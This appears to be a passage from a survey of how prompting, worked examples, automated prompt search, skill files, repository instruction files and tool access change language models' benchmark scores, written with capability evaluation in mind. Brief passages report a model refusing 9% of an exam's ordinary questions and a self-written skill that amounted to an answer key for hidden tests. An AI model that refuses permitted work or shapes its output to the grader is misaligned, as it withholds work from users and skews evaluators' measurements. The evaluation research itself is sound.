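The gains were probably small because training had already taught o1-preview to do what the prompts asked for. Attempts that work through intermediate steps succeed more often, so reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to take such steps even without being asked. Adding "think step by step" to the prompt therefore changes little. Earlier training had a similar effect on formatting, because a model that follows instructions well needs fewer examples of what an answer should look like.

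Prompting still provides some of its earlier gains. The wording of a prompt can change how much computation a reasoning model uses. Nori and colleagues found that o1-preview used more reasoning tokens when told to take its time than when told that the matter was an emergency, and its accuracy tended to rise with the length of its reasoning. Prompts can also supply information that the model never saw in training, such as the conventions of a particular company.

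*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared three small models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Mathstral specializes in mathematical reasoning, Qwen2.5 is a general model with strong reasoning scores, and Llama 3.1 is a general model without an emphasis on reasoning.

| Model | Problem only | With "Let's think step by step" | Best with human-written examples |
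|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

Asking the models to think step by step added 14.1 points for Llama and 2.3 each for Qwen and Mathstral. Qwen and Mathstral started nearer to 100%, which could explain part of the difference, but Llama still gained the most on the logit scale, which corrects for this. Its gain was about 0.75 logits, compared with 0.25 for Qwen and 0.18 for Mathstral. The result fits what happened with o1-preview, but it doesn't prove that reasoning training is the cause, because the three models differ in many ways. All three also date from 2024.

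The last column matters to anyone who tests models, because a tester who reuses a trusted prompt on a new model may record a lower score than the question alone would give. Developers have long reported math scores using human-written examples, and Mathstral's official score on this test was 77.1%. Pushkin and colleagues got 83.8% by removing the examples, which had helped older models but had become a source of underelicitation.

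### When worked examples still help

There is little evidence that worked examples help recent models with mathematics. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that examples with reasoning gave the Qwen2.5 models no gain over a plain request to think step by step, even when stronger models had written the examples. The models mostly ignored the examples and followed the instruction.

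*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that collects puzzles a model has solved correctly and adds them to its prompt as examples. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which wrote only about 14 tokens per move, went from solving 26.3% of puzzles to 32.4%. GPT-5.6 Luna, which wrote about 1,500 tokens per move, fell from 31.7% to 23.2%. Muse Spark 1.2, which wrote even more, fell by 3 points. The other five models changed by at most about a point. Perhaps examples that go straight from a position to a move lead a reasoning model to cut its analysis short.

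Worked examples also lowered accuracy on puzzles set in worlds with altered rules. In *Absurd World* (2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 solved every puzzle without examples but only 88% to 98% with them, depending on the rules. Examples can also lower the accuracy of models that answer directly, without reasoning first. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 89% to 67% on one set of rules.

Examples help most when they contain something the model could not otherwise know. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested current models on a puzzle in which fruit names stand for points in a network, and the model must predict the right name from the pattern. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 examples, and Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus also improved substantially. This shows that strong models can still learn a pattern from examples.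 However, the models ran with reasoning off or set to low and were allowed only 16 tokens per answer, so the test does not show whether they need examples when they are free to reason.

Sorting text into categories is another case where examples can supply missing information, because each labeled example shows how someone has applied the categories. The benefit still depends on the task. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) reports an average gain across 12 models of 23.9 points on news topics but only 3.4 on legal text, and Llama 3.3 70B got worse on both.

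Many-shot prompting puts hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt. Nori and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores kept improving up to thousands of examples, at a higher cost per answer. That work predates current reasoning models, and the GPT-6.1-Terra test used at most 32 examples. A tester with many solved cases would have to try more than that to find out whether the extra examples help.

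### Expert roles, hand-written prompts and politeness

Another popular technique is to assign the model a role, such as "You are an experienced cardiologist". The role adds no medical facts, so it can help only by steering the model toward knowledge or a style it already has. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested many roles on four model families with 2,410 factual questions. Adding a role did not improve accuracy, and the effect of any particular role was largely random.

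Style can matter more on open-ended questions. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) covers 38 expert roles and 1,140 such questions. The plain prompt did better on conceptual and explanatory questions in finance, law, science and technology, where readers often need a short explanation in plain language. A role may still be a reasonable way to request a certain tone, but there is little reason to expect it to make a model more knowledgeable.

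Careful hand-written prompts also add little on recent reasoning models. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, tested one on qwen3.8-flash for financial analysis, contract extraction and mathematics. It changed the score on each task by less than 0.002 on a 0-to-1 scale. On gpt-6 it raised the financial score from 0.686 to 0.697, barely more than the 0.01 that the researchers treat as noise.

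Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of politeness in the Wharton School's *Prompting Science Report 1*. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 198 graduate-level science questions, repeating each question 100 times with each prompt. Switching between "Please" and "I order you to" changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another, but these differences almost entirely canceled out across all 198 questions. Someone who tries both wordings on a single question can therefore easily see a large effect and wrongly assume that it applies generally.

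### Accuracy, reliability and format

The repeated trials also separate gains in majority-vote accuracy from gains in reliability, which a single run would mix together. Under majority voting, a model that answers a question correctly 60 times out of 100 gets the same credit as one that answers it correctly every time, although only the second is reliable.

Meincke and colleagues found that an instruction about how to format the answer affected reliability far more than majority accuracy. GPT-4o answered about 30% of the questions correctly in all 100 trials with the instruction and about 22% without it. Removing the instruction lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on this measure by 12 points. When a question counted as correct if most of the 100 answers were right, removing the instruction made no significant difference for either model. For a dangerous task, reliability matters more when someone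 gets only one attempt, because a person who can try many times and check the results may need only one success.

Formatting can also create the appearance of ability. In experiments by Pushkin and colleagues, a strict grading program looked for the answer after a row of four hash marks. With one worked example, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0%. When the researchers instead prompted the model to state its final number, it scored 86.9%. With 16 examples, the strict score rose to 81.1%, while the score with the final-number prompt fell slightly to 84.5%. The examples had mainly taught the model where to put the answer, but a tester who saw only the strict scores would credit them with a 78-point gain in mathematics.

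Prompt wording can also lower scores. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) searched for a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail on competition math without changing the task. Adding irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut its score from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the placeholder copied from the format instruction instead of an answer. A model that can do the work can therefore score low, and the simplest way to check for this is to read a sample of its failed answers.

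### Prompts found by automatic search

People can try only a limited number of wordings by hand, so researchers now use programs that write prompts, test them and keep the better ones. The best known is GEPA, built by Agrawal and colleagues. GEPA runs the current prompt on a few practice tasks and gives a language model the full record, including the reasoning, the score and any error messages. The model identifies what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same tasks, GEPA scores it on a larger validation set.

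GEPA also keeps any prompt that has the best score so far on at least one validation task, even if other prompts have a higher average. A search that improves only the prompt with the highest average often gets stuck after one good idea, so keeping a varied pool lets GEPA build on several.

On six sets of tasks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0% to 65.2% and Qwen3 8B's from 45.2% to 54.9%, measured on questions the search had not used. For Qwen3, GEPA needed between 1,839 and 7,051 trial runs per task set. Reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, used 24,000 runs and gained 3.7 points on average, although it did better than GEPA on competition math.

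More than two fifths of GPT-4.1 Mini's gain came from HotpotQA, where its score rose from 38% to 69%. The system searches for documents twice, and the original prompt for the second search told the model only to produce a query from a question and a summary. GEPA's prompt explained that the query should find what the first search had missed. For example, if the first document gave the population of a parish and the question was about the whole region, the model should search for the region. Much of the improvement therefore came from describing a task that the original prompt had barely described, and a careful person might have achieved some of it by writing the prompt by hand.

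Tests on 2026 models show smaller and less consistent gains. Lesort and colleagues ran six search programs, including GEPA, on eight models, starting from a one-sentence prompt and scoring the resulting prompts on 559 new chess puzzles. The largest gain was 7.6 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. Four of the eight models improved significantly with at least one program, but the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. No program raised the average score of GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers also had three of the improved models play games against a chess engine, and the better puzzle prompts did not significantly improve the average quality of their moves.

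Yang and Li found no gain from four kinds of prompt search on qwen3.8-flash, and one kind sometimes ended with a prompt far worse than the original. On gpt-6, GEPA improved financial analysis. They put the gain at 0.14, although the scores they report, 0.704 and 0.891, differ by 0.19. They attribute about 0.035 of the gain to rules in the new prompt that GEPA had reconstructed from the grader's feedback. Their usual test set had only 20 examples, so this is weak evidence about either model. But their explanation of when search works is plausible. A better prompt can correct a misunderstanding about the task or its format, but it can't supply missing knowledge or stop a token limit from cutting off an answer.

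Automated prompt search can also raise accuracy while making responses less likely to meet other requirements. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, found that three programs raised exact-match accuracy on HotpotQA by 21 to 34 points. The programs had in effect arrived at chain-of-thought prompting, since the new prompts led the model to reason before giving its answer in the required format. Under a limit of 200 tokens, between 14% and 47% of responses ended before any answer appeared in that format. A limit of 1,024 tokens left enough room for the reasoning, so this problem disappeared and accuracy rose further.

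Prompts found for one model sometimes work on others. The prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points. In the chess study, moving a prompt to another model helped in 31 of 49 cases and hurt in 16. The prompt behind the largest gain made five of seven other models worse. Testing all models with one shared prompt can therefore give a misleading ranking. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) reports that rankings changed significantly once each model had a prompt optimized for it. In the chess study, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was behind Luna and Muse Spark before prompt optimization and ahead of them after it.

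### Why the best of many prompts looks too good

Any method that tries many prompts and keeps the one with the highest score tends to overestimate how well that prompt will do on new questions. A measured score reflects both true accuracy and luck, because a limited set of questions will happen to suit some wordings, and the top-scoring prompt is likely to have been lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that it arises even though the model's weights never change, because the same data is used to choose the prompt and to score it.

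A simple model gives its size. Suppose someone tests K equally good prompts, each with true accuracy p, on n questions, and the luck of each prompt is independent. The winner's score will then be too high by about

m × √(p(1−p)/n)

where m is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.87 for 20 prompts. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 50%, the best of 20 identical prompts will appear to score about 59%. With 1,273 questions and a true accuracy of 90%, the inflation is only about 1.6 points. It is usually smaller in practice, because prompts tested on the same questions share some of their luck.

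*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers chose the best of several rewritten prompts using between 8 and 256 questions, then measured how much of its advantage remained on questions not used to choose it. The advantage shrank by about as much as a noise model of this kind predicted.

The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), a method based on this principle came within 0.1 points of the correct value on a math benchmark. Nori and colleagues also set aside a fifth of each benchmark until they had finished designing Medprompt. With Medprompt, GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on those questions and 90.6% on the rest, so the winner's curse does not explain the gain.

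Choosing the highest-scoring of many prompts inflates the score, but this bias does not weaken a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If an evaluator tries 50 prompts and even the highest, inflated score is below the dangerous level, the selection has not made the model look weaker than it is. The inflation does mislead anyone who uses that score to estimate how much future models will gain from better prompts.

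## Written instructions and skill files

Since 2025, people have increasingly given agents written instructions in files. A skill file, such as one for building pivot tables in Excel, works in any project. A repository instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, covers one software project and is stored with its code.

In controlled tests, the average gain from these files is more than 16 points on one benchmark and close to zero on another. Most of the difference seems to come from how well the instructions fit the task and whether they contain information the model lacked.

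### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (October 2025) introduced the skill format, and the company made it an open standard that December. A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a one-line description and then gives instructions. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. The example in Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* is a folder about a company's brand, with separate files on documents and slide decks, plus a Python program that applies a template.

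An agent may have dozens of skills installed, and reading them all would fill the prompt with irrelevant text. The scaffold therefore shows the model only each skill's name and description at first. If a skill seems to match the task, the model opens its SKILL.md file and can then read a reference document or run a script from the skill's folder. Anthropic calls this progressive disclosure. It saves tokens, but the model may not open a useful skill if its description is vague.

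Most skills are short. In the current version of *SkillsBench*, a benchmark for skills, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million public skills. Of those they could download, 60% were a single file, and the median SKILL.md was about 1,200 tokens long.

Two of their tasks show how much a short text can add. In one, agents use US Geological Survey data to find river stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they improvised statistical methods and passed in 1.9% of runs. With a skill that named the probability distribution the agency uses for floods and gave the function calls to fit it, they passed in 68.5%. In the other task, on hedge funds' regulatory filings, no agent succeeded without a skill that explained where to find the filings, how to read them and how to compare quarters.

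A skill can also supply a working program. One that included a script and tested settings raised the pass rate on its task from 1.9% to 94.4%. Other skills mainly prevent mistakes, such as one for 3D scans that warns the agent not to assume the coordinates are in millimeters.

### Gains on SkillsBench

The first version of the benchmark (Li, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) scored agents on 84 tasks in 11 fields. Each task had instructions written by a person, an isolated computing environment, one or more skills, and tests to check whether the result was correct.

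Agents attempted the tasks under three conditions: with no skills, with curated skills that contributors had supplied and reviewers had checked, and with relevant procedures that the agents had to write themselves before starting. The researchers tested seven combinations of model and scaffold, with five attempts per task, and collected 7,308 valid runs.

| Model | No skills | Curated skills | Self-written skills |
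|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.3% | 48.7% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.0% | 45.3% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.6% | 44.7% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.6% | 44.5% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.6% | 41.2% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3% | 31.8% | 15.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 27.7% | 11.0% |

Curated skills raised every model's score, by 13.6 to 23.3 points and by 16.2 on average. Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the test, scored higher with skills than Opus 4.5 did without them, but Opus 4.5 was still far ahead when both had the same skills.

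The gains varied much more between fields than between models:

| Field | No skills | Curated skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 34.2% | 86.1% | 51.9 |
| Manufacturing | 1.0% | 42.9% | 41.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 20.8% | 44.0% | 23.2 |
| Natural science | 23.1% | 44.9% | 21.9 |
| Energy | 29.5% | 47.5% | 17.9 |
| Office work | 24.7% | 42.5% | 17.8 |
| Finance | 12.5% | 27.6% | 15.1 |
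| Media production | 23.8% | 37.6% | 13.9 |
| Robotics | 20.0% | 27.0% | 7.0 |
| Mathematics | 41.3% | 47.3% | 6.0 |
| Software engineering | 34.4% | 38.9% | 4.5 |

Agents started from almost the same pass rate in healthcare and software engineering, so room to improve doesn't explain the difference between those two gains.

On 16 of the 84 tasks, agents did worse with the skills. The largest drop, 39.3 points, was on a task about merging classification trees. Li and colleagues suggest that some skills add conflicting advice or needless steps to work the model could already do.

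Some sources give the benchmark's average gain as 12.66 points. That number comes from a figure caption in the first version and is probably an error or a leftover from a draft. The seven gains in that version's results, shown in the first table above, average 16.2 points, and the caption also swaps the number of contributors with the number of tasks they submitted.

The current version has 87 tasks, 18 combinations of model and scaffold, and 9,396 runs. Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. The tasks changed between versions, so the similarity to the earlier gain of 16.2 points doesn't show that the effect stayed constant as models improved. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) found that the 87-task release shares 79 tasks with an earlier set of 86, and that some of the shared tasks now have different instructions, skills or environments.

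Healthcare also no longer has its own category. Natural science gained the most (28.8 points), and software engineering gained 11.6. Thirteen tasks scored lower with skills, but the largest loss was 7.4 points. With 54 runs per task in each condition, that is a difference of four runs, which could easily be chance. Li and colleagues read some of the runs and describe skills that led agents to use needlessly heavy methods or tools they couldn't debug. That is plausible, but the scores alone are weak evidence of harm.

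Both versions also suggest that agents gain more from fewer skills and shorter documentation. In the current version, scores rose 19.0 points on tasks with two or three skills and 10.1 points on tasks with four or more. They rose only 0.7 points on the five tasks with the longest documentation. However, these comparisons are between different tasks, and the researchers did not run the better test of giving agents a short and a long skill for the same task.

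### Skills that models write for themselves

In the first version, self-written skills lowered the average by 1.3 points across the five combinations tested. The models' notes were often too vague to help; they might, for example, recommend a data-processing library without naming the functions to use. In fields such as manufacturing and finance, models often didn't recognize that they needed specialized knowledge.

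For the current version, Li and colleagues had one session write the skills and a fresh session of the same model use them. Across three combinations of model and scaffold, these skills lowered scores by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with using no skills, while curated skills raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

The content of the skills that models wrote explains only part of the drop in performance. In 10 of the 12 runs that the researchers examined in two of the scaffolds, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills, so their content couldn't have made it worse. In the third scaffold, both sessions shared one attempt, and writing skills sometimes used up the effort needed for the task.

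Some self-written skills stated errors as fact. On the 3D-scan task, the model's own skill gave the coordinates as millimeters, and agents that followed it reported a mass wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the tests to accept the millimeter reading too. The clearest success came from a session in which the model wrote its skill in the environment where the tests ran. That skill named the faulty components and listed what the tests would check, so it was closer to an answer key than to a reusable procedure.

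### Popular skills on ordinary software work

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with skills and built tasks around them. The researchers took 98 public software skills from a marketplace's leaderboard and paired each with a real repository. A model then read each skill and wrote ten tasks it should help with, plus tests for each task. Four model-scaffold combinations attempted every task once with the skill and once without. The researchers loaded the skill directly so that agents couldn't overlook it.

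Over 3,920 pairs of runs, the average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. In the benchmark's first version, 39 of the 49 skills gave no gain, and the average gain was 1.2%. In the current version, 92 of the 98 skills had no statistically significant effect, four helped and two did harm. With 98 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could produce about five significant results, so these six are not all reliable. The study could also have missed modest effects because it tested each skill on only ten jobs. The skill for SymPy, the algebra library in the earlier bug example, raised scores by an average of 6.7 points, which was not significant. The change ranged from a loss of 0.7 to a gain of 17.5 depending on the model and scaffold.

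The largest effects are more convincing because the runs show how they arose. A skill for Viper, a library that manages program settings, added 17.7 points. Agents used the library in all 40 runs with the skill but in only 20 of 40 without it. Without the skill, they often wrote their own, less complete code. The models evidently knew about Viper already, and the skill made them use it consistently.

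A skill for a testing tool called Vitest added 41.3 points for GPT-5.4 mini in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and had no reliable effect in the other three combinations of model and scaffold. Without the skill, GPT-5.4 mini installed the project's test software in only four of ten jobs, and in the rest it submitted code without running the project's own tests. The other agents nearly always installed the software even without the skill. The value of a skill therefore depends on what the agent would have done without it, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

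Good advice can also lead an agent to disregard the task's instructions. Han and colleagues describe a task in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to put four automation files in a folder called ci. A skill contained a template for such files, but its first line named a different folder. The agent copied the template's location and passed 2 of the 16 checks, whereas without the skill it followed the instructions and passed all 16. Of the 118 pairs in which a skill lowered the score by at least 50 points, a third had output that was missing or in the wrong place.

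### Finding the right skill in a large library

Users rarely have a skill that someone has already matched to their task. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) used 84 SkillsBench tasks and a library of 34,198 public skills to measure what happens when that help is gradually removed.

| Skills available to the agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
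| Curated, with an order to load them all | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| Curated, agent decides what to load | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| Curated, mixed with others from the library | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Agent searches the library, curated skills included | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches the library, curated skills removed | 38.4% | 19.7% |
| None | 35.4% | 20.5% |

Choosing the right skills was difficult even before models had to search for them. When Claude could decide which skills to open, it opened all the curated ones in only 49% of runs, and in 31% once other skills were mixed in. The best search method put about two thirds of the curated skills among its top five results. When only general skills were left, Claude gained 3 points. Qwen and a third model, Kimi K2.5, scored slightly lower than with no skills, perhaps because they spent effort on unhelpful advice.

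However, opening more skills doesn't guarantee better results. Kimi opened at least one curated skill in 86% of runs, compared with 62% for Claude. Telling Kimi to load all of them didn't change its score.

Liu and colleagues then let the agent rewrite the skills it had found. The agent read them, tried the task, judged the result without seeing the hidden tests, and combined the useful parts into a new skill before starting the task again. This raised Claude's score from 40.1% to 48.2% when the library included the curated skills. Without them, the score stayed about the same (38.4% before and 37.9% after). So a model can write useful instructions when it has relevant material to work from.

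The researchers also tried the method on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which wasn't designed with skills in mind. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 57.7% of tasks without skills, 61.4% with skills it had found, and 65.5% after rewriting them. Part of the last gain may come from the trial attempt, since the study didn't test an agent that makes such an attempt without skills.

*SkillRet* (2026) reports a much smaller effect for the same model in the same scaffold, Claude Code. On 80 Terminal-Bench tasks, the model scored 65.5% without skills and 65.8% with skills from an automatic search, at a slightly lower cost. The two studies' scores without skills differ by 7.8 points, as much as the whole gain Liu and colleagues found. The choice of tasks may explain some of this difference, but unreported differences in set-up could affect scores as much as the skills did.

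### Instruction files for a single project

Repository instruction files avoid the search problem because they are in known locations. Agents usually read the main file at the start. Some also read a subfolder's file when they open something in that folder, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents. The files typically describe the project's structure, test commands and coding conventions. *Agent READMEs* (2025) gives the example of a bioinformatics library whose file has just 21 lines.

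More than 60,000 public repositories have instruction files for coding agents, and companies that make these agents recommend them. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the files help agents complete tasks. The researchers collected 138 tasks from 12 less well-known Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. Four models attempted each task with the developers' file, with a model-generated file, and with no file. The researchers also tested generated files on 300 tasks from SWE-bench.

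The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points on average, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Generated files lowered it by 2 points on the new tasks and 0.5 on SWE-bench, and neither drop was significant. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). Generated files raised costs by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

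The agents did follow the instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the higher cost. But project overviews didn't help them reach the relevant code sooner, probably because they can find it by searching.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no gain in correctness in tests of two agents on three Python repositories. The study was small, so it could rule out only gains larger than about 10 to 15 points. One way of supplying the files reduced unnecessary runs of the full test suite. Both studies judged code by whether it passed tests. Neither measured whether the files made agents follow a project's style or other conventions, though developers commonly write them for that purpose.

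### Why the results differ

The table from Liu and colleagues gives the best evidence that how well skills fit the task matters, because only the skills change while the model and tasks stay the same. Curated skills that Claude had to load added 20 points, and general skills that it found itself added 3.

Researchers disagree about how general the curated skills are. Li and colleagues required each skill to cover a class of problems and rejected any that contained a task's file names, special constants or expected outputs. Liu and colleagues argue that the skills still come close to a solution guide. For a task about counting flood days, the three skills explain how to download the water levels, give the address of the flood thresholds and include code for the counting. Li and colleagues' own analysis partly supports this objection. Among the ten tasks with the largest gains, they found skills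 that specified the exact file format or mathematical property that the tests checked.

The selection of tasks also raises the SkillsBench average. Contributors had to submit tasks that were much easier with skills, and reviewers rejected those that showed no measurable difference. The skills came from the top quarter by quality, averaging 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for all public skills. The 16.6-point gain is therefore an estimate of how much good skills help on tasks where skills are useful. SWE-Skills-Bench comes closer to measuring what a user gains from installing a popular skill, although a model wrote its tasks, and they may not resemble ordinary requests.

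Prior knowledge explains much of the rest. SWE-Skills-Bench and the studies of instruction files cover only programming, which makes up a large part of models' training and is where SkillsBench also found some of its smallest gains. The scores are also on different scales, because SWE-Skills-Bench gives credit for each check passed, while SkillsBench counts a task as solved only if every check passes.

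The average over popular skills is the less useful number for judging a claim that an AI can't do a task, because someone determined to complete that task can write instructions for it or pay an expert to write them.

### What the pattern across fields implies

Li and colleagues think skills help most in fields whose procedures are rare in training data. The low gains in software and mathematics fit that explanation, as do the high gains in healthcare and manufacturing. But they didn't measure how much training data the models had seen from each field, and robotics, which is also specialized, gained only 7 points. Each field also had few tasks, averaging fewer than eight in the first version and ranging from 5 to 16 in the current one. The quality of the skills may also have differed between fields.

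The data show that a model can fail a specialized task almost every time, then succeed in most attempts once it has a page or two of expert instructions. So when a model fails such a task without instructions, evaluators can't tell whether it lacks the ability or only the procedure. To find out, they would need someone who knows the field to write the instructions, since instructions written by the models themselves were a poor substitute. It is unknown how much expert instructions would help in fields that haven't been tested.

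Of the fields tested, cybersecurity is the most obviously connected to dangerous capabilities. Skills added 23.2 points there in the first version and 18.9 points, on seven tasks, in the current one. On one task, detecting network intrusions, the pass rate rose from zero to 81.5%. But that task is defensive, as is another, repairing a known vulnerability, so the results don't show how much written instructions would help a model carry out an attack.

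## Access to search, code execution and other tools

Written instructions can specify which database a model should consult, but the model can't read an entry until software fetches it. Developers report that tools raise their 2026 models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 4 to 14 points. On some other tasks, a model has no realistic chance of succeeding without the right tool.

### One tool call

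Suppose a user asks for the mass of a protein and gives only its entry number in a public database.

1. The scaffold puts a description of each available tool in the prompt, with its name, its purpose and the information a request must contain.
2. The model writes a request in that format, such as the name of the database tool followed by the entry number.
3. The scaffold recognizes the request, pauses the model and queries the database.
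4. The database returns the protein's sequence, several hundred letters that each stand for one amino acid, and the scaffold appends them to the prompt as text.
5. The model continues from the longer prompt. It might now write a short Python program that adds up the masses of the amino acids, which the scaffold runs in the same way.

The tool descriptions, requests and results all use up part of the token budget.

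This small job shows three ways a tool can help. It can supply information, here a sequence that the model lacked or at least could not recall letter by letter. It can do exact computation, here a sum of hundreds of numbers that the model may well get wrong without a tool. It can also give feedback, such as an error message that lets the model correct its program if the program crashes on an unexpected letter in the sequence. A search engine mainly supplies information, while a Python interpreter supplies computation and feedback.

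### Paired scores on Humanity's Last Exam

The most direct evidence comes from running one model on the same questions with and without tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports scores with and without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions by Phan and colleagues, and Kimi (2026) does the same for its open-weight model Kimi K3. The table also includes Anthropic's April result for Claude Mythos Preview on the same exam.

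| Model | No tools | With tools | Gain in points | Reported by | Token limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | Anthropic | 1 million in both runs |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | Anthropic | set out in an earlier card |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | Anthropic | set out in an earlier card |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | Anthropic | up to 3 million with tools |
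| Claude Fable 5, with fallback | 53.3% | 63.0% | 9.7 | Kimi | not stated |
| Kimi K3 | 43.5% | 56.0% | 12.5 | Kimi | not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5% | 58.0% | 13.5 | Kimi | not stated |

For Fable 5.1, the tools were web search, web page fetching, code execution, and a way to call tools from inside a program. The 4.1-point gain is about 100 more correct answers out of 2,500. This is a net figure, so tools may have helped on more questions than that and hurt on a few.

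Fable 5 appears twice in the table, and its two gains differ by 3.7 points. Anthropic's June *System Card* gives a third pair of scores for the same weights, 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, under the name Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with looser safeguards. The three scores with tools are within 1.5 points of each other, so most of the disagreement comes from the runs without tools, which range from 53.3% to 59.0%. Safeguards may explain some of it. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions in an outside test, and "with fallback" means that another model can answer when Fable 5 refuses. Fable 5's measured gain varied between testers by more than the 2.9 points that separate Anthropic's three models in the September card, so the table doesn't reliably show that tools help Kimi K3 three times as much as Fable 5.1.

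Some developers publish only the score with tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 57.2% with tools and no score without them, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the tools contributed. That is lower than Fable 5.1's score without tools, although Astra beats Fable 5.1 on several other science and mathematics tests.

### Unequal budgets

A run with tools often gets more computation than the run without tools it is compared with. Anthropic limited this difference for Fable 5.1 by capping both runs at one million tokens and turning off compaction, in which the scaffold replaces earlier text with a summary to make room for more. For Mythos Preview, the scaffold compacted the run with tools every 50,000 tokens and let it continue to 3 million tokens in total. Anthropic listed this allowance only for that run, so some of the 7.9-point gain may come from working longer. Even with the same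 cap, the two runs may use different amounts of computation, because a model that can't look anything up may stop far short of the cap.

Kimi's releases contain similar differences. Kimi capped the plain run of K2 Thinking, a 2025 model, at 96,000 thinking tokens while promoting the model's ability to scale up both its thinking and its tool calls. The K3 model card, *Kimi K3*, specifies one sampling setting for single-step tests, such as the plain exam, and another for agentic tests. The sampling difference probably matters little, but it means the tools were not the only thing that changed between runs.

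Running a model with tools also requires decisions that don't arise without them, such as how much old tool output to keep in the prompt. For K2.5, Kimi kept only the latest round of tool messages during the exam, a rule that a user asks about in *Context Management Reproducibility*. Such rules don't always have much effect. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, Kimi reports that K3 scored 91.2% with compaction and 90.4% with a million-token window and no compaction.

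### What code adds without search

Developers usually turn on both search and code for Humanity's Last Exam, so its results can't show which one produced the gain. Kimi also ran four sets of image questions with and without Python, which comes closer to isolating the effect of computation and feedback. The sets are MMMU-Pro, which has college-level questions; CharXiv, which has charts from scientific papers; MathVision, which has math problems with diagrams; and ZeroBench, which has very hard visual puzzles. A ZeroBench puzzle counts as solved here if any of five attempts succeeds.

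| Test | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 81.6% → 83.4% | 83.0% → 84.6% | 78.9% → 82.7% |
| CharXiv | 84.8% → 91.3% | 84.6% → 89.1% | 80.5% → 89.9% |
| MathVision | 94.3% → 97.8% | 95.8% → 97.8% | 86.7% → 97.1% |
| ZeroBench | 23% → 41% | 17% → 35% | 17% → 34% |

Python adds least on MMMU-Pro, which makes sense because a program can crop an image, enlarge a corner of it or measure the height of a bar, but MMMU-Pro depends more on knowledge of the subject. The MathVision row is a good reason to be wary of ranking models by their scores without tools, since the gap between the best and worst of the five models Kimi compared shrank from 9.1 points without Python to 1.8 points with it. Opus 4.8 looked clearly weaker at visual mathematics until it could use Python.

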